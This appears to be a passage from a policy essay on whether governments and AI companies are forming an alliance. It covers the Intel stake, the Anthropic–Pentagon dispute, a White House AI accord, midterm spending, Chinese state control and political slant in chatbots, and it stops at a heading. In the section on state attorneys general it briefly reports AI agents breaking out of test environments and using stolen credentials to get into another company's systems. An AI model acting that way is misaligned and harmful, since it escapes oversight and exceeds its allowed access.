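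The choice of supplier seems to matter most. Apex has only a third of the council's seats, but the other six members use its systems to write proposals, compare options and decide what information is safe to share. If the council also ran a rival's models, or older ones that its own engineers understood, Apex would find it much harder to steer its decisions. Citizens in the story have the same problem, because most of them ask Apex or Paradox models for advice. In 2026 they could ask an open-weight model instead, though a government so frightened of China might well ban the Chinese ones.

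80,000 Hours also gives reasons why such a scenario might not play out. Voters, journalists and most people who are powerful today stand to lose from it, and would fight it if they could tell what was happening. Anyone who suspected that AI didn't reliably pursue its users' goals might also hesitate to use it to gain power.

### Older partnerships

Private companies have held public power before. Singh and Reuel note that by the nineteenth century the East India Company had a private army, ran a system of government and collected taxes. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) adds that it controlled half of global trade early in that century. He accepts that today's technology companies may have less economic or military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The East India Company also ruled people far away who had no vote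 in Britain, whereas an American AI complex would have to answer to American voters. The British Crown ended the company's power by taking over its rule in India in 1858.

President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" is a closer match. Chesterman explains that Eisenhower worried about the arms industry's influence on military procurement and defence policy. Such influence doesn't require a company to govern anyone. In January 2025, President Joe Biden similarly warned of a "tech-industrial complex", a phrase Chesterman adopts. Chesterman's main concern, which is closer to capture than to an alliance, is that power is moving from governments to companies, partly because governments fear that new laws would drive innovation elsewhere.

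The Cold War complex also depended on public money. Common Wealth reports that in the mid-1960s the US government paid for two-thirds of the research and development at electrical equipment companies, which then included IBM and AT&T. That dependence gave the government influence over them. By contrast, Microsoft's active Pentagon contracts in 2025 were worth about $1.5 billion in total, roughly half of one per cent of its revenue for 2024 alone, so a threat to cancel them would put little pressure on the company. Common Wealth argues that the big cloud companies mainly want political help from the government, such as lighter rules at home and support against regulators abroad.

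Governments and companies may also cooperate because similar people run them. According to Carvalho's summary, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the word "technostructure" in *The New Industrial State* (1967) for the network of skilled people across the public and private sectors. Executives, scientists and administrators who share training and an outlook can coordinate without a contract. But they had influence because they were hard to replace, and AI could make them easier to replace.

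### Rivalry within an alliance

Some observers doubt that states will let companies share their power. In Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), the international relations scholar Stephen Walt argues that "the smart money would be on states over technology". He observes that the number of independent states has grown since 1945 because people still want the security and autonomy that self-government provides. The Week adds that governments can restrict technology companies or break them up, while companies have so far been unable to do the same to governments. China used its power over companies between 2020 and 2023, in a purge that Chesterman says wiped trillions of dollars off share values and ended with the online retailer Alibaba split into six parts.

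Companies have reasons to stay independent of their governments. Halden would struggle to sell its model abroad if foreign customers thought its home government could read their data or cut off their access. Common Wealth notes that American cloud companies are building data centres around the world and offering other governments a "sovereign cloud", which makes the companies less dependent on Washington's political support. These companies also see China as a vast market, whatever their government thinks of it.

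Despite these good reasons to expect conflict, governments and AI companies could still form an alliance, because a government with the power to break up a company may not want to use it. The political scientist Ian Bremmer once expected a showdown, but in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* he describes a fusion of state and corporate power. He argues that AI and other frontier technologies can't scale without state support, so some technology leaders who used to dream of escaping the state are now trying to capture it. In China, by contrast, he sees companies serving the Communist Party.

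Common Wealth calls the American government and its technology companies "frenemies" that fight each other over how to divide power but cooperate to gain more of it over everyone else. They can strike bargains even over access to global markets, as when the government allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell some advanced chips in China in return for 25% of the sales. Both sides also make concessions, with the companies accepting defeats in competition cases that don't hurt them much and the government accepting its growing dependence on technology it can't inspect.

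One weakness of this account is that almost any evidence fits it, because a subsidy counts as friendship and a lawsuit as enmity. We can ask instead whether the conflict protects anyone else. If Halden and the interior minister argue about the price of software for searching citizens' messages, their rivalry doesn't protect the citizens. Halden would check the minister by refusing to write the software, as would a court by forbidding its use. A fine may not be a check if Halden can pay it and carry on as before.

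## How closely are governments and AI companies tied today?

Governments and AI companies help each other a great deal in both the United States and China. Whether that amounts to an alliance depends on whether anyone still refuses to help, and on what happens to those who refuse.

### What Washington gives the industry

In August 2025 the US government became one of the largest shareholders in the chip maker Intel. Intel said the government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company. The purchase needed no new money from Congress, because $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had been awarded under the CHIPS Act of 2022 but had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

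The deal also cancelled conditions on $2.2 billion that Intel had received earlier, under which the government could have recovered money or taken a share of the profits. The government gave up these two ways of holding Intel to its promises and acquired a financial interest in its share price. A month later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and in December the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, cleared the investment. I know of no sign that the stake affected that decision, but the government was reviewing a deal from which it stood to gain as a shareholder. Intel doesn't make frontier models, so this is evidence about the government's ties to chip suppliers more than to AI labs.

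The US government also helps companies build data centres. A presidential order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, is meant to shorten environmental reviews and open federal land for construction. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Few newcomers could meet either threshold, so the order seems to favour large companies. Six months earlier, President Biden had signed an order offering federal sites for AI data centres, which suggests that the support doesn't depend on one party.

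The military also buys from the labs. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even the full $200 million is small for companies of this size. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, 150 times as much (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). When the Pentagon had a dispute with one of the labs, it made stronger threats than cancelling a contract.

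### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Elected officials answer to voters for what the military does, the law already limits what it can do, and a private supplier with a veto over military decisions would hold public power that nobody gave it. Anthropic replied that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The company also thought its models weren't reliable enough to run weapons alone.

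Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to yield. Otherwise, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since together they treated the company's model as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which Congress had intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

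Anthropic sued in March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, soon suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts for the time being but free to work with other agencies. Amodei still signed a safety agreement at the White House alongside the president in September, though Basu describes him as still a "MAGA bogeyman" at that point.

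This kind of conflict can protect people outside it, because Anthropic was refusing to let the state do something to citizens. It is also evidence against the idea that companies and the government have already merged. But the refusal constrained the Pentagon less than it might seem, because the Pentagon could turn to another lab. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses, but it accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had rejected, so the limits depend heavily on who interprets the contract. Competition among labs, which protects customers from high prices, also made it easier for the Pentagon to get around Anthropic's refusal. If all the labs had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or try to force a lab to drop them.

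### The order against state AI laws

American states have passed more AI laws than Congress has, so the companies' supporters in Washington have tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to get some of the same result without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, had several parts:

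- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered too burdensome.
- States with laws on that list could lose part of their federal broadband money.
- White House advisers were to draft a law that would override the states, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

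The order made it riskier for a state to regulate AI, since the state might have to pay for a lawsuit and go without some of its broadband money. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a ban on state AI regulation. That overstates it, because only Congress or the courts, not a president, could override a state's law.

States are still pressing for AI regulation. Attorneys general from 26 states and territories, led by New York's Letitia James, wrote to the leaders of Congress on 23 September 2026, according to the newsletter Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*. They called themselves bipartisan, though the newsletter mentions only one Republican. The letter followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General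 Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) recounts the worst known case, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorneys general argue that such acts would probably be crimes if a person had committed them.

The attorneys general asked for federal oversight of safety testing, run by experts, and for the government to lead the response to incidents and publish its findings. They also wanted the people who make critical safety decisions to be free from pressure to maximise profit. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026) adds that a federal law must preserve the states' own AI laws and let the attorneys general enforce the federal rules as well. The states could then continue enforcement if the White House lost interest in it.

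### The White House accord

The White House gave a very different answer six days after the date on that letter, when Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but didn't sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

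The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
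2. A team inside the company checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside does its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says some of this might eventually become law. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of it or had promised to.

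Nobody enforces the accord, and it contains no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as expecting the companies to police each other, because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. It also reports Zuckerberg's account that the company leaders drafted the principles themselves. This is fairly close to the Halden example, in which the company's lawyers wrote the licensing rules. An important difference is that Halden's rules kept its rivals out, whereas the accord applies only to the companies that signed it and barely binds them.

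Reactions to the accord were divided. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled, according to Basu, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Among the academics Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, Shri Narayanan thought it balanced innovation and regulation. Robin Jia objected to relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, because the public bears the consequences of what the labs do in their race. Before the accord existed, the attorneys general had written to Congress to warn against relying on an industry that couldn't police itself.

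Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, worries that the largest labs are becoming the natural choice to write safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. As long as the accord is voluntary, it costs those rivals nothing. The worry would become serious if Congress turned the text into law without adjusting it for small companies. Competition authorities also usually keep a close watch on regular meetings among the leading sellers in a concentrated market, and here the president has encouraged such meetings.

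Five days after the signing, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. They were Jay Clayton, who heads the intelligence services, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president and the treasury secretary would also take part, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Stan notes that the force has no budget or legal authority. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that in mid-October the White House's AI task force adopted a charter with a 120-day deadline, which falls in February 2027, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks.

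Ferguson is supposed to help coordinate with OpenAI and Anthropic while the FTC, which he chairs, investigates both of them over the escaped agents. Stan reports that he was in the room when they signed the accord. The government is still checking the companies, but the same official now has to investigate them and maintain good relations with them. The FTC is also investigating METR, the research group that assessed Anthropic's speed-up. The accord's third layer depends on outside evaluators like METR, and they may become more cautious about taking part if doing so can lead to an investigation.

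### Does this amount to capture?

To count the ways AI companies influence their regulators, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five groups, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection shared by the researchers' own circle. The researchers chose the other 75 more systematically, by sampling relevant Reuters stories from 24,629 Google News results around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

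Two people separately marked the mechanisms they saw in each article. They agreed completely on 21 articles and partly on 44, and had no mechanism in common on the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and settled on 249 instances. The low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same list of mechanisms might have reached quite different totals.

The results also depended heavily on the source of the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' circle and 3% of those from Reuters. The figures for officials moving between government and industry were 24% and 5%. People who collect articles about capture will find many examples of it, but Reuters may also miss lobbying because much of it happens in private.

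I think the larger difficulty is what the paper counts as capture. Apart from mechanisms concerned with public debate, the most common were companies ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. A company that breaks privacy law is defying the state, which is nearly the opposite of directing it. The paper also includes exaggerating what AI can do, although a regulator could ignore the exaggeration. The counts alone don't support the paper's conclusion that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency, since it doesn't claim to measure how much capture occurs or how it affects the rules.

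The study is more useful on the arguments people make for going easy on AI companies, which appeared in almost half of the articles. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in a race. Both officials and companies used these arguments. In eight articles, a government had adopted the industry's framing and someone argued from economic competitiveness. That fits Carvalho's account, in which a government that needs growth sides with the companies without being bribed.

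### What the election money bought

AI companies also spent money to influence which lawmakers would regulate them, mostly through super PACs, groups that may spend without limit on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the combined total for the AI and cryptocurrency industries in the 2026 midterms at $250 million, so the AI share is smaller.

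Most of the races the super PACs entered were for safe seats, but most of their money went to competitive races. By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 of the competitive races, and the side the industries backed had lost nine. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), their biggest bet of the general election failed in that state, and most of the Republicans the AI groups backed lost.

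The money probably didn't cause these candidates to lose. Democrats won control of Congress, so a group that had backed Republicans in close races would have done badly in any case. AI may have contributed to the swing, though. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races. A few days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. At the September meeting, Trump said that the executives had agreed to give more to local schools or reduce energy costs in places where they build.

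*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that the super PACs were undefeated in races their candidates would have won anyway. That spending may still do more than raise their success rate. A donor who helps a certain winner doesn't change who sits in Congress, but may find it easier to get a meeting afterwards. Election results can't measure this influence, which would show up only in how those members vote.

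AI money also funded both sides, as two wealthy factions of the industry fought over how strictly the state should regulate them. A group called Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First's side. Carvalho hopes this kind of rivalry within the elite might protect the public, and in 2026 it did at least give voters a choice.

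According to Birhane and colleagues, Musk alone gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 elections, as much as the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent on the 2026 midterms. The donations didn't secure his position, and by June 2025 the two men were insulting each other in public and Trump was threatening to cancel Musk's government contracts. At the lunch in September 2026, though, Musk sat at the president's left.

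Total spending on lobbying is harder to measure. Chen estimates $1.2 billion for AI in 2026, but this probably includes the whole budget of any organisation that lobbied on AI among other things, since all industries together spent about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024.

### How the Chinese Communist Party controls companies

In China the state has several ways of directing a private AI company, and most don't require a new law. Company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and Party rules call for one wherever at least three members work. These organisations often do little in practice, but they give the Party a channel into management. The state has also taken "golden shares", stakes of about 1% that carry special rights. In 2021 a state investor bought 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint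 one of its three directors.

The Chinese government also influences AI companies from outside. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and follow rules on what their models may generate. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The government is also a large customer and investor. In early 2025, state funds set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to invest in AI.

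The crucial difference from the United States is that Chinese companies have much less freedom to challenge their government. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, and a judge could rule in the company's favour while the president was denouncing it. Chinese law also allows companies to sue government agencies, but the courts are under the Party's leadership, and an AI company that sued the security services over surveillance would be taking an extraordinary risk. The crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2023 showed founders that the state can punish even a firm as large as Alibaba.

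### What facial recognition did for both sides

Whether governments and AI companies strengthen each other is hard to measure. The best measurements come from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. The study combines almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of news reports, and with records of new software registered by Chinese AI companies.

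The economists first tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy AI. Purchases of facial recognition and the high-resolution cameras it needs rose in the months after unrest in the same area. A growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget, so the economists also looked at the unrest that the weather could explain. People are more likely to protest on a fine day, but fine weather gives the police no other reason to order cameras. Purchases rose after this unrest too.

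It is harder to test whether the technology then reduces unrest. Police buy the most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras appear to cause protests. The economists instead compared how much good weather affected unrest in different places. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition for public security, weather that would normally bring people out produced less unrest than it did elsewhere.

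The companies also gained. Firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. Some of it was for commercial customers, and the firms also became more likely to export. Competitors without contracts suffered no detectable harm, so the state doesn't seem to have just moved business from one firm to another.

Access to government data is part of the explanation. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts from police agencies that had many surveillance cameras with contracts from agencies that had few. Companies that worked for the camera-rich agencies later wrote considerably more commercial software. A contract gave them access to video that no private company could have collected, and they could use what they learned from it in products for shops and banks.

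*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) finds that China is more likely than other countries to export AI surveillance technology, and that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China. They buy more in years of domestic unrest. American exports of the same technology don't follow this pattern, and neither do Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. The purchases also coincide with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but the imports may not have caused it, since a government that is already becoming more repressive would presumably buy surveillance technology anyway.

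Together, these studies are strong evidence that a state and its AI companies can strengthen each other. However, they compare Chinese localities with one another and don't measure how secure the regime is as a whole. In November 2022, well after the period the data cover, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

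Applying the results to newer AI takes some guesswork. A facial recognition company needs images of faces, and the Chinese police had more of them than anyone else. A language model learns mostly from text, code and practice at tasks, and a company can get most of that without the police. State contracts therefore probably help companies like DeepSeek improve their products less than they helped the camera firms. State demand could be stronger, though, since a language model can read messages as well as recognise faces, and the state still holds the data that a surveillance product would need. Researchers could test this by repeating the procurement study with language models to see whether local governments buy more of them after unrest.

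### Recent friction in China

Since 2025 the Chinese leadership has been courting the companies it used to punish. Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in February 2025, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. In August the government launched "AI Plus", a plan to put AI into most of the economy that aims for over 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The government depends on its AI companies to meet such targets, which gives the companies some bargaining power.

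But the Chinese government and the country's AI companies still have different interests, especially over chips. The companies want Nvidia's chips because they work well, while the government wants them to buy Chinese ones so that American export controls lose their force. In 2025 officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with those controls. The *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator then told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip. It also reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei's chips and the attempt failed. In these cases the state was willing to slow down its own leading companies to become less dependent on the United States.

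Chinese AI companies may remain under the Chinese government's control even after they leave the country, as the case of Manus suggests. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal in January 2026, and the country's planning agency prohibited it in April.

### Where the two countries stand

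China comes closest to a state that commands companies. Chinese AI companies have reasons to refuse the government, as the dispute over chips shows, but they mostly comply because they have little choice. The government also supports the industry generously, and the industry supplies it with tools of control. This looks like an alliance from the outside, and it may have been one for the facial recognition firms.

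The United States is harder to classify because it has elements of all four arrangements. The market for frontier models is concentrated. The Pentagon tried to command Anthropic. AI companies drafted the principles that the White House then adopted as its safety policy. The president and most of the large AI companies also have something like an alliance, in which he protects them from regulation and they give him investment, growth and a public show of responsibility. The exception was a company that he tried to punish after it refused him.

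That alliance doesn't yet include the rest of the American government. A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, 26 attorneys general asked for binding rules, and voters rejected many of the candidates the industry had paid to promote. Even the FTC is investigating two of the signatories. The record supports Premise 2, that governments and AI companies have reasons to merge, fairly well for the White House but less well for Congress, the courts and the states. A federal law that made the accord the only rules for frontier AI and overrode state laws would bring the United States much closer to a full alliance. So would a final ruling that the government may blacklist a supplier for limiting how the military uses its product.

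## What part does ideology play?

A government and an AI company could join forces purely because each gains from it. Under Premise 3, a shared ideology also holds them together and makes the alliance acceptable to everyone else. Ideology here means a shared set of beliefs that justifies an arrangement of power as right or necessary. AI could also help spread an ideology, because whoever controls a popular chatbot can influence what it tells people about politics, and some may change their minds.

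### How people justify inequality

In *Capital and Ideology* (2020), the economist Thomas Piketty argues that every society has to justify its inequalities or risk the collapse of its political order. Medieval clergy and nobles claimed to earn their privileges by providing prayer and protection. In the nineteenth century, defenders of property warned that if a state began to question how people had acquired their wealth, it would have no obvious place to stop. Today the rich tend to justify their wealth by appealing to merit.

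Sweden is one of Piketty's main examples of how quickly such an order can change. In the late nineteenth century, richer Swedes had more votes in local elections, and in dozens of rural municipalities a single person cast over half of them. Within a few decades, Sweden had become one of the most equal countries in the world. Piketty concludes that inequality comes from ideology and politics more than from technology or the economy. But Swedish workers had also formed strong unions, and employers couldn't run their factories without them, so we can't tell from this case how much the change in beliefs achieved by itself.

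If Piketty is right, companies that gain great power from AI will need to justify having it, and a government that helps them will need to justify not restraining them. The companies' supporters already offer several such justifications.

### Why the builders think they should build

Rivalry with China is the most direct argument for an alliance between the state and technology companies. The US government's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. *The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, argues that engineers have a duty to help the US compete. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska works there. They argue that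 Silicon Valley grew up on government projects, then wasted its talent on shopping and photo-sharing apps, and now owes the country help with its defence. They think this help should include building AI weapons, because rival states won't pause while Americans debate the ethics.

Palantir earns money when governments take this advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. A more serious objection is that a race for dominance has no agreed finish line. An emergency that justifies secrecy and exemptions this year could justify them indefinitely. Karp and Zamiska's best reply is that a democracy that can't defend itself won't keep its freedoms either, and that engineers who refuse military work are overruling elected officials. But this reply depends on courts and voters still being able to hold those officials to account, and an alliance might weaken them. (Whether racing would make anyone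 safer is a separate question.)

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, claims that technology can solve any material problem and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument hardly depends on a foreign enemy. People who call themselves accelerationists want to speed up technological change deliberately, and they believe a regulator who delays a useful model is choosing to let people die.

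Andreessen also answers worries about concentration by citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and that the rest goes to society. Carvalho points to a less optimistic history, *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson find that new technology doesn't automatically make most people richer. Much depends on whether it replaces workers or helps them, and on whether workers can bargain for a share of the gains.

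A company that kept only 2% of the value its AI created could still gain a lot of power. If Halden's model added $5 trillion a year to the economy, Halden would keep $100 billion of it, and the hospitals that use the model would still depend on it. Accelerationists can fairly reply that delay also has victims, whom nobody counts. They also have grounds to oppose a cosy alliance between companies and the state, since Andreessen lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among his enemies.

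A very different argument starts from the dangers of AI. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei rejects "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, but he also criticises American policymakers who deny any risks. One danger he lists is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" could use powerful AI to dominate the world.

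Any founder can claim to be the responsible one. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. Each new company added to the competition that worried its founders. Anthropic's supporters can cite its refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI's readiness to step in suggests that a responsible leader may achieve little unless the same rules bind its rivals. Amodei thinks some binding rules will be necessary but wants them to be as light as possible.

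### Rules on what chatbots may say

China has the most direct rules on the political content of AI. Its 2023 rules for public AI services require companies to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party officially lists twelve of these, including patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Party understands them. The rules also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

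A technical standard from February 2024 turned these phrases into requirements that companies could test. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they were supposed to refuse, and answer at least 95% of another set, which covered subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore had to produce a model that would discuss the Chinese system in acceptable terms, because a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

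The American rules apply only to models the government buys. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) or its test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks the rules, the company has to pay to remove the model.

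The order isn't neutral about ideology. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company that wants to keep its contracts has a clear reason to move its model away from those ideas, and much less reason to worry about a slant in the other direction.

Officials have found the order hard to turn into contracts. A Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), reports that a trade group representing companies including Microsoft and OpenAI called the draft terms vague and unworkable, because language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its contract clause in late September 2026. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions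 clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency cut the list of "unbiased AI principles" and asked only for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that meant, and feared that officials could use it to reject any content they decided was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the earlier drafts. The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October that makes compliance mandatory and gives buyers template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

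Unlike Chinese companies, American companies can still sell any model they like to the public. This difference could shrink if American companies train one model for all their customers and adjust it to suit the government.

### Owners, training data and slant

A chatbot's owner can change its politics without needing a new law. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Two months later, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions.

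Interventions this crude are easy to spot, and they don't seem to have given Musk a chatbot that reliably argues from the right. The Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to six chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya (Vivek, 2026, *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*). *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini's model presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. 商傳媒 reports that 43% of Claude's answers were left-leaning, 47% presented both sides, and none were only right-leaning.

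A test like this depends on how someone labels the arguments, and it treats a one-sided answer as slanted even where one side has most of the evidence. However, Sean Westwood and colleagues, whose questions the Post used as its model, had found something similar in 2025 when they asked about 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to see a left-leaning slant, though Republicans saw a larger one. The slant probably comes mostly from the training data and the way companies train their models to behave. It is nearly the opposite of what the Trump administration wants, which is evidence against the idea that American AI companies are already spreading the government's ideology.

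Governments can also influence models through the training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six studies of this in *State media control influences large language models*. Comparing countries, they found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That could have other causes, so they further trained an open-weight model on news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. The model's answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. In two tests of commercial models, the same questions about China also got more positive answers in Chinese than in English.

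These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. In a follow-up, their co-author Solomon Messing gave newer models half of a phrase from state-coordinated media, and they completed it correctly much more often than the older ones. Companies clearly haven't filtered this material out, though a model can recite a phrase without endorsing it.

State media probably affects language models most in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A government that publishes a great deal and silences its critics can therefore affect foreign companies' models without passing a law or buying shares, and perhaps without intending to.

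### How well chatbots persuade

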